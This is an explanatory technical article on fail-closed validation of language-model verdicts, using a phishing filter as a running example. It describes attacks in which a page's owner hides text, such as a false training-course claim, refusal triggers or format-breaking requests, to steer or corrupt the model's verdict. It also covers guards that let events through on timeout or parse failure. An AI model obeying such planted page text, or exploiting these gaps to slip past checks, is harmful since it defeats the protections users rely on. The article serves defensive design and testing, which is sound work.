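# Fail-closed output validation for LLM verdicts: rejecting ungrounded answers and falling back to the more severe label

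## What it means for a model's verdict to fail closed

Fail-closed output validation is a safeguard in software that acts on a large language model's answers. Some companies have a model judge whether a web page is a scam, or whether a security alert needs a person's attention, and another program acts on the label the model returns, which is called its verdict. Before that program acts, ordinary code called a validator checks the answer and accepts or rejects it. The system fails closed if it blocks or escalates the item when a check fails or gives no answer, and fails open if it lets the item pass.

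"Fail closed" has a second meaning in AI research. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) uses the term for a property trained into a model, rather than a check on its output. A model with this property has several independent internal pathways to refusing a harmful request.

### One page through a phishing filter

A phishing page imitates a bank, a shop or a mail service in order to collect passwords. Suppose an employee follows a link to a page that looks like a Microsoft login but sits on an unrelated domain. The company's filter holds the request, loads the page itself and gathers the address, the HTML source and a screenshot. It sends these to a language model with an instruction to judge the page. The model returns a record in JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read:

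```
{
  "label": "legitimate",
  "rationale": "The page is a security exercise run by a university.",
  "citations": ["This site is part of a training course"]
}
```

The program blocks or admits the page based on the label. The rationale is for a person who may review the decision later, and the citations are the passages from the page that are supposed to support the label.

*Clouding the Mirror* (Koide, Nakano and Chiba, 2026) tested filters of this kind. The simplest version asked a model whether a site was phishing and received JSON with a true-or-false field and a rationale. It did not ask for citations, which a validator could have compared with the page.

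The program can fail to get a trustworthy verdict in four ways. There may be no verdict because the service timed out or the model refused to answer. The verdict may be unreadable because the model left out the label or wrote YAML instead of the expected format. It may be unsupported because the text it cites isn't on the page or has no bearing on the label. Finally, someone may have manipulated the verdict, as in the record above if the page's owner hid the sentence about a training course in HTML that the model reads but the employee doesn't see.

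An attacker can use steering to deliberately cause the other three failures. Koide and colleagues planted phrases meant to trigger a refusal, requests for the wrong output format, and tasks designed to use up the model's token budget (the amount of text it may process). In several cases the model's rationale still mentioned signs of phishing, but the structured part of the answer was corrupt, so the program never received the model's sound judgement.

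Every test page was phishing, so they counted an attack as successful whenever the extracted value was missing or anything other than "true", reasoning that a refusal or a malformed record breaks an automated pipeline just as a wrong answer does. By this measure, attacks on the simplest version succeeded on 39.9% of 2,000 test pages with GPT-5 (August 2025 version) and on 84.7% with Llama 4 Maverick. Without the planted text, both models labelled all the underlying pages correctly.

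The scoring rule suits a filter that fails open or stalls. A program that blocks the page whenever the value is missing would let through only the pages with a readable "false". A fail-closed rule would therefore eliminate part of those percentages without any improvement in the model, though probably not the larger part. The most effective technique, a false claim of an educational or research purpose, worked mostly by changing the judgement itself, which produces a well-formed but wrong record.

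### The order of the checks

A validator for the phishing filter can proceed like this:

1. Wait for an answer up to a fixed time limit. Reject if none arrives or if the model refuses.
2. Parse the record. Reject if it is unreadable, lacks a required field or carries a label outside the permitted set.
3. Look up each citation in the page and test whether it supports the label. Reject if it does not.
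4. Look for signs that the page tried to steer the model. Reject if they are strong enough.
5. If every check has passed, act on the model's label. Otherwise assign the fallback label and log which check failed.

The order is partly forced, because a program must be able to read a record before it can look up the record's citations. It also puts first the tests that need little compute and give certain results. A record either parses or does not, but "supports the label" and "strong enough" are matters of degree, and the code that checks them will sometimes be wrong.

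Even parsing can be more or less strict. InjectDefuser, the defence that Koide and colleagues propose, repairs minor formatting errors before it treats a record as suspect.

### Labels, errors and base rates

The severity order ranks the possible labels by how restrictive their consequences are. In the phishing filter, "admit" is the lenient label and "block" is the severe one. A label's severity indicates little about how harmful the item is, so a page that steals card numbers and a page that steals a newsletter password get the same label.

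With three labels, the ranking takes more thought because the designer first has to settle what each label does. In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) describe a checker that reads a programmer's prompt before it reaches an AI coding agent and looks for passwords, customer data and other material that should stay inside the company. Its labels are ALLOW, REVIEW and BLOCK. When they measure how much sensitive material the checker keeps from the coding model, Park and colleagues count REVIEW with BLOCK rather than as a middle category. That is right if a prompt marked REVIEW is held until someone reviews it. If the prompt went through and was reviewed later, REVIEW would belong much nearer to ALLOW.

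The fallback label is the one the validator assigns after rejecting a verdict. It can be the severe label, an abstention or a referral to human review. PolicyGuard's stated design always uses the severe label, returning BLOCK after a timeout (ten seconds by default), an unreadable response, a service error or an unrecognised decision. The reason Park and colleagues give is that a missed leak exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm merely inconveniences a developer. That comparison of harms may not hold for a filter whose false alarms cut people off from a hospital's booking page.

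Their test also shows how much the number of blocked prompts depends on the definition of "unreadable". Of 927 answers in the final test, 93 were not valid JSON. The system did not block those prompts, but used a looser extraction routine to recover a decision from the text. If harmless prompts were as common among those 93 as in the whole test, blocking them all would have stopped about 56 harmless prompts because of formatting alone. The system wrongly blocked 17 prompts in the whole test.

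Every page that passes through the phishing filter ends in one of four cells:

| | Program blocks the page | Program admits the page |
|---|---|---|
| **Phishing page** | correct block | missed harm |
| **Legitimate page** | false block | correct admission |

Compared with a program that acts on any readable label and admits everything else, a fail-closed validator whose fallback label is "block" can only turn admitted pages into blocked ones. A page with a rejected "phishing" verdict is still blocked, while a page with a rejected "legitimate" verdict is blocked instead of admitted. Missed harms therefore cannot rise and false blocks cannot fall, however good or bad the checks are. On its own, a drop in missed harms is weak evidence for a validator, because one that rejected everything would bring them to zero.

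The trade-off in failing closed depends heavily on the base rate, the share of harmful items among those the system sees. Park and colleagues built a data set of 2,000 prompts, of which 982 (49%) were sensitive. In the final test, the checker missed 13 of 368 sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 17 of 559 harmless ones. Of the 372 prompts it blocked in those two groups, 355 (about 95%) were sensitive.

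If the same checker screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are sensitive, it stops about 96 of the sensitive prompts and about 300 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about a quarter of the stopped prompts are sensitive, although the checker's error rates have not changed.

Blocking on an outage is even harsher, because an overloaded server times out on harmless and harmful pages alike. Suppose a phishing filter checks 10,000 pages, 1% of them phishing, and 2% of its requests time out at random. A rule that blocks on timeout then stops two phishing pages and 198 legitimate ones. If attackers cause the timeouts, phishing pages make up a larger share of the failures. An operator who cannot tell random timeouts from induced ones therefore does not know what share of the blocked pages are phishing.

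### Where the principle comes from

The principle is half a century older than these filters. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers, and they credited the idea to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and grant it only under conditions that its protection scheme identifies.

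*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit, through which nobody can enter from outside and which people inside may use only in an emergency. (The same door has to open outwards in a fire, so the safe state depends on whom the door is protecting.)

A programmer can write the phishing filter to fail open or to fail closed. The first version blocks the page if the model's label is "phishing" and otherwise admits it. The second admits the page only if the label is "legitimate" and every check has passed. Both behave the same on sound, well-formed records. When the label is missing, the second version blocks the page, but the first admits it, even if the programmer never decided that it should fail open.

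Saltzer and Schroeder gave two arguments for the permission style. First, the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some objects, so denying access to those by default is safer. Second, people notice mistakes sooner, because a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing it, whereas one that excludes people tends to fail by letting them in, which can go unseen in normal use.

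The first argument transfers well to a model's verdicts, since no designer foresees every odd answer a model may return, but the second transfers less well. A user locked out of her own file knows she is entitled to it and complains. An employee who is wrongly shown a phishing warning doesn't know that the site is safe, and may well believe the warning and go elsewhere. False blocks can then go as unnoticed as missed harms. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a symptom of possible trouble that deserves careful review, and did not offer the principles as absolute rules.

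MITRE later catalogued the opposite practice as a defect in a community-developed list of software and hardware weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, is titled "Not Failing Securely", has the alternate name "Failing Open", and cites the 1975 paper. A product has this weakness when its design makes it respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. A design is therefore defective in this sense only if the designer could have chosen a stricter option. MITRE attributes the weakness mostly to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down.

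The entry's main example is a network switch, which normally sends each machine only the traffic meant for it. When its address table overflows, a switch may broadcast all traffic, as a hub does, and an eavesdropper can then listen in. An attacker can cause the overflow by flooding the table with forged entries. The phishing filter has the same weakness if it lets a page through when the model refuses to answer, because an attacker can then make the model refuse instead of persuading it that the page is legitimate.

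The most recent of these texts is the 2025 Top Ten from OWASP, a non-profit group whose list of web application risks many developers use as a checklist. Its tenth category, "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", is new. According to Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), the category applies when an application fails to prevent an unusual situation, fails to identify it, or responds to it badly or not at all. One example in eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* is a system that fails open when it should deny access. The article recommends designs that fail closed.

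Failing open is only one part of the category. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, which takes its mappings from OWASP's text of November 2025, lists 24 weaknesses, including division by zero and error messages that leak information. Several others closely match faults in code that reads model output carelessly: failure to handle a missing parameter, improper handling of extra parameters, an unexpected return value, and a missing default case. A filter with branches for "phishing" and "legitimate" but none for other answers, such as "suspicious", is missing a default case.

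The two modern entries mostly concern conditions that a program can recognise as errors, and a missing or unreadable verdict is such a condition. An unsupported or steered verdict is different because it looks like any other record. The 1975 principle arguably still covers it, since permission based on false evidence is not valid. But the validator has to detect the problem first, and it can be wrong and discard a correct verdict. Blocking on a doubtful verdict therefore requires evidence about how often the doubt is justified, whereas blocking on an empty answer may produce false blocks but discards no verdict.

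## When the verdict is missing, late or unreadable

The phishing filter's first check establishes whether the model has returned a usable verdict at all. If it has not, the result is an operational failure, which ordinary code can detect without a second model:

```
function get_record(page):
    deadline = now + 10 seconds
    repeat at most 2 times:
        reply = ask_model(page, deadline)
        if the deadline has passed:     return BLOCK, "timeout"
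        if reply is a refusal:          return BLOCK, "refusal"
        if reply is a service error:    reason = "service error";    try again
        record = parse_json(reply)
        if parsing failed:              reason = "not valid JSON";   try again
        if a required field is missing: reason = "missing field";    try again
        if the label is not permitted:  reason = "unknown label";    try again
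        if there is any other field:    reason = "unexpected field"; try again
        return record                   # go on to the citation check
    return BLOCK, reason
```

BLOCK is the fallback label here, and the text beside it goes into the log. If the validator crashes, the calling code should also block.

### What each line rejects

The deadline covers both attempts, so the employee never waits more than ten seconds. PolicyGuard, the prompt checker for coding agents, has the same default limit. Park and colleagues report that in its final test the median answer took 0.67 seconds and 95% of answers arrived within 2.4 seconds. At those speeds, a ten-second limit would usually leave time for a second attempt.

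Parsing should apply to the whole reply. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models review mathematics written in the proof language Lean, parses replies this way. One of its formats is a JSON object, optionally inside a Markdown code fence, whose verdict must be exactly "Correct" or "Incorrect", including the capital letter. The parser rejects malformed JSON and never infers a label from the explanation.

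It also rejects duplicate keys. If a record contains `"label": "phishing"` and later `"label": "legitimate"`, Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value without a warning. Another program may keep the first, and then the filter and its log would hold different verdicts for the same page.

Valid JSON may still lack the label. The pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal witnesses, extracts the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace and parses it, but doesn't separately check that the fields are present. When a call or a parse fails, the pipeline logs the failure and moves on to the next item. That is reasonable in an experiment, which can tolerate missing data, but a filter has to decide what to do with the page the employee is waiting for.

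The rule on unexpected fields is the easiest to relax. An extra "confidence" field does no harm, whereas a field named "corrected_label" may contradict the verdict. A designer can list the extra fields the program may ignore and have it reject any others.

Retries can admit harmless pages that an unreadable reply would have blocked, but they also give a hostile page another chance to be admitted. Suppose the model answers "legitimate" for a legitimate page 88% of the time, answers "phishing" 2% of the time and gives an unreadable reply 10% of the time, and that attempts are independent. Retrying once after an unreadable reply raises the chance of admitting the page from 88% to 96.8%, and unlimited retries would raise it to 97.8%.

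A phishing page might produce "legitimate" 5% of the time, "phishing" 55% and an unreadable reply 40%. One attempt admits it 5% of the time, two attempts 7%, and unlimited attempts 8.3%. In this example, attempts after the second add 1 percentage point of correct admissions and 1.3 percentage points of missed harms, so it makes sense to stop at two.

The pseudocode doesn't retry refusals, because a page's content often causes the refusal and its owner can provoke one deliberately. A service whose model often refuses harmless pages at random might reasonably allow one retry for refusals too.

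### Three replies

Here are three replies to the filter's request:

```
A   {"label": "legitimate",
     "rationale": "The domain belongs to the company named on the page.",
     "citations": ["Northfield Supplies customer login"]}

B   {"classification": "legitimate",
     "rationale": "Ordinary staff login page.",
     "citations": ["Staff portal"]}

C   I can't help decide whether this page is legitimate.
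```

Reply A passes every line and goes on to the citation check. The filter doesn't admit the page yet, because a well-formed record can still be wrong.

Reply B has no "label" field. The program tries again, perhaps with a note about the missing field, and blocks the page if the second reply is also faulty. A more tolerant program could accept reply B. For example, the parsing routine in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) renames "classification" to "label" and "explanation" to "reasoning".

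This repair is defensible because the programmer fixed the list of alternative names in advance and the model did write a label in a separate field. It also needs a rule that rejects any record containing both names with different values. If the routine finds no label at all, it assigns "unknown", which counts as a safety failure of the tested model. That never happened in 72,620 judged outputs, so the strict fallback did not affect those results.

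Reply C is a refusal, and the program blocks the page at once.

### Preventing unreadable replies

A designer can avoid many of these rejections by constraining the model's output. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how much a judge model's verdicts vary from run to run. When it requested verdicts as plain text, parsing failed on about 24% of one judge's replies and almost none of another's, a gap the study attributes to a generation bug. The study then switched to structured output, in which the service restricts the output to a schema (a formal description of the permitted fields and values). It also required a re-run to stop if parse errors exceeded a limit, at first 1% and later 0.5%. A live filter cannot stop in the same way, but a similar limit could alert its operator.

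*Pinned and Still Unstable* cautions that format restrictions can change a model's behaviour on reasoning tasks, and its schema places the reasoning before the verdict. A schema with only two labels also has no option for an uncertain verdict, so some replies that would otherwise have been unreadable may come back as well-formed guesses.

Good formatting is also no evidence of good judgement. Park and colleagues ran the same policy on four models:

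| Model | Valid JSON | Sensitive prompts held back | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.9% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.5% | 64.1% | 14.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 100% | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 86.4% | 1.8% |

The two models with perfect JSON let through about three to four times as many sensitive prompts as the first model did.

### Defaults in opposite directions

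PolicyGuard's written rule is to block the prompt after any operational failure, because a leak cannot be undone. The tested system instead recovered decisions from unreadable replies, so the results in the table above for its main model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, do not measure that rule. Park and colleagues give no separate error rate for the recovered decisions. They also used synthetic prompts and did no dedicated adversarial testing of the checker.

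*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes a detector with the opposite default. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model ignore its safety rules. The detector splits a long text into segments, has a model label each one MALICIOUS or SAFE, and flags the whole text if any segment is malicious. If the model's reply for a segment can't be parsed as JSON or as a Python dictionary, the program labels the segment SAFE by default, with a confidence of zero and the explanation "Segment classified as SAFE." Another step replaces phrases about parse failures in the explanations.

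Shavit gives no reason for this default. One possible reason is that strict handling blocks too many harmless texts when each text has many segments. If 1% of replies were unreadable and each text had 20 segments, blocking on any unreadable reply would stop about 18% of harmless texts. Retrying the affected segment would avoid most of these blocks without declaring the segment safe.

Because one malicious segment is enough to flag a text, an attack spread over several segments can still be caught when one reply is lost. This rule gives no protection when the whole attack is in the segment whose reply failed, and a text under 200 characters has only one segment. Some later keyword and encoding rules can still flag such a text. The substituted explanation also leaves a person reading the record unable to distinguish a segment that the model judged safe from one for which the program had no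 judgement. Shavit's formal definition of the detector's outputs includes a third value, ERROR, but the parsing step never assigns it.

In the tests, the detector caught 92.5% to 98.0% of attacks, depending on the model. Those figures do not show how many of the misses were parse failures.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools and exchanges messages to complete a task. The guard uses three "experts", each a separate prompt to a small model. One looks for manipulation in the user's message, one for manipulation in a tool's result, and one for tool calls that the user did not want. Each expert returns ALLOW or BLOCK in JSON, which the program validates against a schema. All three are instructed to answer ALLOW in ambiguous cases.

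This default applies when the expert is in doubt, whereas Shavit's applies when an answer is missing. An expert that follows it still returns a readable verdict, so the checks in this section would not detect it. Kachuee and colleagues don't directly give a reason for the default, but it may be to limit false positives, which they capped at 1% when optimising the prompts. An agent triggers the experts' checks many times in one task, so even rare false blocks add up.

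Attacks succeeded in 27.1% to 30.9% of cases without the guard and in 4.2% to 8.8% with it, depending on the agent's model. The guard lowered success on harmless tasks by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. A guard that is lenient in doubtful cases can evidently still greatly reduce successful attacks. It is unknown whether a strict default would have done better, because the experiments removed whole components and did not test the opposite instruction.

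The timeout rule is harder to defend. An operator can set a deadline for the system-level checks on each event. If the deadline passes, the program cancels the unfinished checks, records the timeout and lets the event through. Kachuee and colleagues give no reason for this either. An attacker who can slow the checks down could get past them without getting any model to classify the content as harmless.

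MAS-Guard's expert on tool calls skips any call that the tool's definition marks as read-only, but it checks the call if that mark is missing or malformed. This strict default adds only one model call, whereas a block could end the user's task.

### Guessing a label from unreadable text

When the fallback is to block, repairing an unreadable reply can change the outcome only by admitting a page the filter would otherwise have blocked. The value of the repair therefore depends on how accurate the recovered "legitimate" labels are.

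The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, tries six methods in turn. It first looks for a verdict in a box, and as a last resort it takes the last occurrence of "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. With the phishing filter's labels, this final method would read reply C as "legitimate", because that is the last label in the refusal. The method is more reasonable in its original setting, where some judges had only ten tokens for an answer and often wrote little more than the label.

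*Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) studied whether judge models become more lenient when told the consequences of their verdicts. The parser first looks for "UNSAFE" and then for "SAFE" on the verdict line. If it finds neither, it tries patterns such as "not safe", then a numeric score, and finally asks GPT-4o-mini to classify the reply. As described, the parser would label a verdict line that reads "not safe" as safe, because it would match "SAFE" before trying the "not safe" pattern.

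Gupta and colleagues report that the parser found a verdict in all 18,240 judgments and that they excluded none. But in some groups their detailed results list fewer judgments than the design implies, such as 129 instead of 150. Complete coverage also isn't evidence of accuracy, since a parser that always produces a label would achieve it even if some responses contained no verdict.

Asking a second model has the same weakness, which *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) measured. In the study, three models extracted verdicts from other models' analyses of code for security flaws. When an analysis ended with a verdict line, they agreed with it on a median of 96.8% to 99.9% of samples per model. About 5,200 samples for each extracting model had no verdict line, and for these the extracting models answered "vulnerable" 44% to 57% of the time and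 gave no answer 0.2% to 0.3% of the time.

The second models thus almost always produced a verdict, even though the first model had not. The spread from 44% to 57% means that two of them must have disagreed on at least about one sample in eight. In a filter, whether those pages got through would depend on the choice of second model.

The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of judge models, follows a more useful policy. It accepts harmless variations, such as "Response A" instead of "A", but treats missing, ambiguous or conflicting decisions and unfilled copies of the template as invalid. It does not infer a verdict from free text. The phishing filter could do the same by accepting variations in how a label is written and rejecting any reply in which the label itself is in doubt.

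### Verdicts that the program misreads

A parser can also turn a clear verdict into its opposite. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched a judge's reply for CORRECT before INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the program recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT. The totals revealed the error because they included none of the wrong answers that people had already seen in the transcripts. The fix was to match whole words and check for INCORRECT first.

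No rule for missing verdicts would have caught this, because the program always had a permitted label. The study recommends checking the distribution of verdicts for impossible values before trusting any of them. A phishing filter that has gone a month without returning "phishing" is similarly suspect.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, encountered a similar fault with content guards, which are models that label prompts safe or unsafe. They compared the scores the guard gave the two labels at the position where the verdict should appear, rather than having it write out its answer, and counted a block when "unsafe" scored higher. One guard emits two line breaks before its verdict, so reading the scores at the first position gave it a block rate of zero, even though it blocks almost everything.

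At the wrong position, both labels had almost no probability, but one was still more probable than the other, so the comparison always yielded a verdict. Zhang and colleagues now report the average combined probability of the two labels and treat the run as a format failure if it isn't close to one. A validator could apply the same test to each item and reject the verdict when the combined probability is low.

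### Verdicts that never reach the decision

Even a correct and readable verdict is useless if the program does not act on it. NeMo Guardrails, a framework for adding safety checks to language-model applications, had a detector that searched outputs for forbidden patterns. The detector found a match and reported it, but no code used that result to block the output, so the output went through.

In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced this case and 17 others from 11 groups of projects. In each case, the application ran normally, but evidence or the result of a check failed to reach the point where it was needed. Fourteen of the 18 cases affected an enforcement step, such as blocking an output or interrupting a tool call. The other four affected the input to a verifier or safety prompt, or a record used for monitoring.

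Liao confirmed each case with a test he calls a canary contract, which sends a known, harmless marker, such as a forbidden tool name or a fake password, along one path through the software. The test then checks whether the monitor received the marker and whether the program took the intended action. Liao ran each test on the version just before a public repair and on the repaired version, and counted the case only if the test failed on the earlier version and passed on the repaired one.

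Both checks are necessary. In the NeMo case the detector received the marker, so a test of visibility alone would have passed. The marker must also be in only one field, because if a tester puts it in every field, the monitor may find it in an old one and the test will pass even though the new field is unprotected.

The lost result in NeMo is one of five cases in which a check's output did not trigger the action. In another five, the evidence had moved to a part of the data that the monitor did not read properly, such as a tool call nested inside a message. In four cases, two fields described the same event and the monitor relied on the wrong one. The remaining four involved a new kind of input, such as images or live text streams, that the monitor did not inspect.

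Failing closed would help with only some of these. If NeMo had required an explicit "no match" before releasing an output, the missing connection would have blocked everything and somebody would soon have noticed. Failing closed would not help when an image never reaches the detector, because the detector correctly reports "no match" for the text it did receive and the program then releases the output.

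Liao excluded cases in which the older version failed closed, so his collection cannot show how often a strict default keeps such faults contained. It also does not show how common the faults are, since he chose cases he could reproduce reliably. A check of 55 randomly chosen code changes confirmed no such faults, and a later check of 300 recent change requests confirmed one.

A useful canary for the phishing filter would be a test page whose only suspicious feature is a fake Microsoft logo in the screenshot. The test should confirm that the screenshot reaches the model. It should then replace the model's reply with a fixed "phishing" record and confirm that the program blocks the page. The same setup can test the fallback by replacing the reply with a timeout, a refusal or a record with a renamed field, and checking that the program blocks the page each time.

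## Checking that the citations support the verdict

Once a record has proved readable, the grounding check tests whether the evidence it cites exists and supports the label.

This is easier if the filter numbers its evidence before sending it to the model. Here is the fake Microsoft login from the first example in numbered form, followed by the model's record:

```
e1  address        northgate-courses.example
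e2  page text      "This site is part of training course 214
                    at Northgate University."
e3  page text      "Sign in with your Microsoft account."
e4  password form  sends to mail-check.example
e5  register       no entry for northgate-courses.example

{
  "label": "legitimate",
  "rationale": "The page is a phishing exercise for course 214
                at Northgate University.",
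  "citations": [
    {"id": "e2",
     "quote": "part of training course 214 at Northgate University"}
  ]
}
```

Item e5 comes from a register, a list the company keeps of known domains and their owners. The page is phishing and its owner wrote e2 to mislead the model, so a good validator would reject this record. It can apply six checks, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. The cited identifier exists. Plain code can test this.
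2. The quotation occurs in the cited item. Plain code can test this too.
3. Names and numbers in the rationale match the cited item. Code compares them, but it first has to find them in the text.
4. The evidence is of the kind that the label requires. Code applies rules that a person has written.
5. The passage entails the claim. This usually takes a second model.
6. The passages together cover the whole verdict. Code can go through a fixed list of questions, but a model has to judge the answers.

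The example passes the first three checks and should fail the other three.

### Identifiers and quotations

The program checks an identifier by looking it up in the list of items it sent, which includes "e2" but not "e9".

Microsoft's *VeriTrail* is a research tool that finds unsupported statements in text produced by models over several steps. Its program splits the source into numbered sentences, and a model returns the numbers of the relevant ones. The program discards any number it did not assign and retrieves the sentences matching the rest. Because the model does not copy out quotations, the evidence cannot contain an invented sentence. If the model selects no sentences, VeriTrail labels the claim "Not Fully Supported" without another model call.

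Discarding an invented identifier is safe only if the program then checks whether the remaining evidence is enough, because otherwise a verdict can lose half its support and still pass.

An existing identifier may also point to irrelevant evidence. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a model recommends whether a bank should dismiss, monitor or escalate each money-laundering alert. The system gives the model numbered evidence from bank policy, customer data, transactions and earlier cases. Every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one item, and the record must list supporting evidence separately from contradicting or missing evidence. A program then checks that the identifiers exist and that amounts and dates agree with the evidence. If a check fails, the model receives a specific error message and tries again.

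Torres and colleagues tested the design on synthetic data:

| System | Cited identifiers that exist | Sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures they mention |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the evidence bundle | 62% | 54% |
| Model with the bundle | 96% | 83% |
| Full system | 98% | 88% |

In the full system, only 2% of the identifiers were invented, but about one sentence in eight cited evidence that didn't contain the sentence's names or figures. Judging by the 2%, some records still had invented identifiers after the model's retry. A fail-closed validator would reject those records.

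The quotation check searches the cited item for the quoted words, ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and punctuation. It should also require quotations to have a minimum length, because a short one such as "your account" would match almost any login page.

Exact matching rejects a sound verdict if the model makes a small error in copying a quotation, but looser matching can accept a quotation whose meaning has changed. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) uses loose matching to estimate how far to trust a judge model's verdict. Its Evidence Grounding Score is the share of quotations in the judge's reasoning that count as genuine, weighted by length. A quotation counts as genuine if at least 80% of its tokens (words or parts of words) overlap with the source.

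Suppose a page says "This site is not operated by Microsoft" and the model quotes "This site is operated by Microsoft". Every word of the quotation is on the page, so it passes an 80% threshold.

Qi and colleagues combine the grounding score with six other features, such as how many reasoning steps agree with the verdict, and do not report how well the score alone predicts errors. On three kinds of check with GPT-5.4-mini, the combined estimate flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts for human review and caught 71% to 88% of the errors. Given the judge's accuracy on those checks, roughly 30% to 60% of the flagged verdicts were correct. That is acceptable if a person reviews them, but a filter that blocked every flagged page would be wrong much more often than the headline figures suggest.

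In the phishing example, the quotation is word for word and the check passes. It cannot detect that the quoted sentence is false.

### Names, numbers and kinds of evidence

The example's rationale mentions Northgate University and the number 214, and both occur in e2. A program that checks only names and numbers can confirm this, but it can't detect that the rationale has "phishing exercise" where e2 has "training course".

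*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested a checker of identifiers, names, numbers and kinds of evidence. In the system it describes, conventional software picks the best credit cards for a customer, and a language model explains the choice. The model writes each claim as a record listing the evidence identifiers, names and numbers it relies on. Four "gates", all plain code, inspect these lists, and the customer sees only the claims that pass all four.

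The first gate looks up the identifiers, and the second compares names with a permitted list. The third requires every number to match a permitted string exactly. The fourth requires each type of claim to cite the right kind of evidence, so a claim that a card's fee is worth paying must cite the record containing the break-even calculation.

Three models each wrote 150 explanations with all the evidence in front of them. The model then had one chance to repair its claims, using the checker's error messages. The ranges below run from the best to the worst model:

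| Gate | Errors before repair | Errors after one repair |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier exists | 1–6 | 0–4 |
| Name is permitted | 0–47 | 0–43 |
| Number matches | 0–388 | 1–97 |
| Evidence is of the required kind | 885–985 | 652–841 |

The share of claims that passed rose from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o-mini and from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B went from 40.1% to 41.3%, a difference that could be chance. But passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67 for Sonnet and from 4.29 to 3.58 for Llama. The share rose for these two models because they wrote fewer claims, and on balance they did not turn failing claims into passing ones. A second repair of Sonnet's claims had no clear effect.

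Nearly all the remaining errors concerned the kind of evidence. In a smaller rerun, 138 of 139 such failures cited evidence of the wrong kind, though the right kind was usually available. The original prompt did not specify which kind each type of claim needed, although the repair messages did. A rejection of this sort shows that the citation is wrong, but the claim may still be true.

Gupta also asked three people to judge 25 claims, ten that the first three gates had accepted and 15 that they had rejected. All three agreed that four of the rejected claims were properly grounded. The main cause was number formatting, because the model had written 2400.0 where the list had 2400.00. Comparing numerical values instead of strings would prevent this kind of false rejection.

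The same test exposed a false acceptance. One claim mentioned "general purchases", which was not on the permitted list, but it passed because its citation fields were empty. The parser turns missing citation fields into empty lists, and a check that every item on a list is valid passes when the list is empty. Some types of claim also had no rule about the kind of evidence required, so a claim of that type could pass all four gates without citing anything. A validator for the phishing filter should therefore require at least one citation before it checks whether the citations are valid.

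VERITYGATE's number gate also accepts any number that occurs anywhere in the evidence, so a claim could give one card's fee as another's and still pass. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studied this kind of error in papers that AI research agents wrote. Of 53 claims whose numbers could not be traced to the stated source, a strict program accepted seven and a verifier based on Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19. All 19 were among the 47 claims with a wrong source.

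Code also misses errors in claims it cannot extract from the text. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared a program that checks claims against reference values with a method that asks a model the same question eight times and flags disagreement. On formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, the program caught 31% of the errors and repeated sampling caught 67%. The program did best on properties for which it could reliably extract the claim.

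The rule about the kind of evidence is probably the most useful low-compute check for a phishing filter. A designer could require every "legitimate" verdict to cite at least one item that the page's owner could not have written. The example fails because its only citation is text from the page. The program can apply this rule without deciding whether the sentence about the course is true or who put it there. However, irrelevant evidence of the right kind, such as the register entry for a different domain, can still satisfy the rule.

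### Entailment and coverage

A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is. "This site is part of training course 214" does not entail "The page is a phishing exercise", because a course can have an ordinary website. A program that compares words does not detect this, so designers usually have a second model check whether the passage entails the claim.

Such models are better at detecting contradictions than missing support. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gave seven models legal claims to check against court decisions. The models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not mention. For one model, GLM-4.7, the rates were 1.2% and 9.6%. This weakness matters for a phishing filter because a deceptive page seldom contradicts the claim that it is legitimate, but contains no good evidence for it.

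Models can also miss contradictions. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026) tested four models on claims from FEVER, a public dataset in which people labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked the Wikipedia sentences that settle it. The models identified only 6% to 31% of the refuted claims as contradicted. The samples were small (50 claims for three models and 200 for the fourth), and the models saw only five retrieved passages per claim, which may not always have included the decisive one.

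The lowest rate came from Claude Opus 4.7, which often chose a fourth category, "complementary", for claims that add a valid perspective without conflicting with the evidence. Kamelhar's scoring counts these claims in a report's favour. The category raised the number of reports that could proceed from 18 to 100 out of 200, which Kamelhar presents as a benefit. But a filter using the same rule would admit pages because nothing contradicted them, which is a much weaker standard than support.

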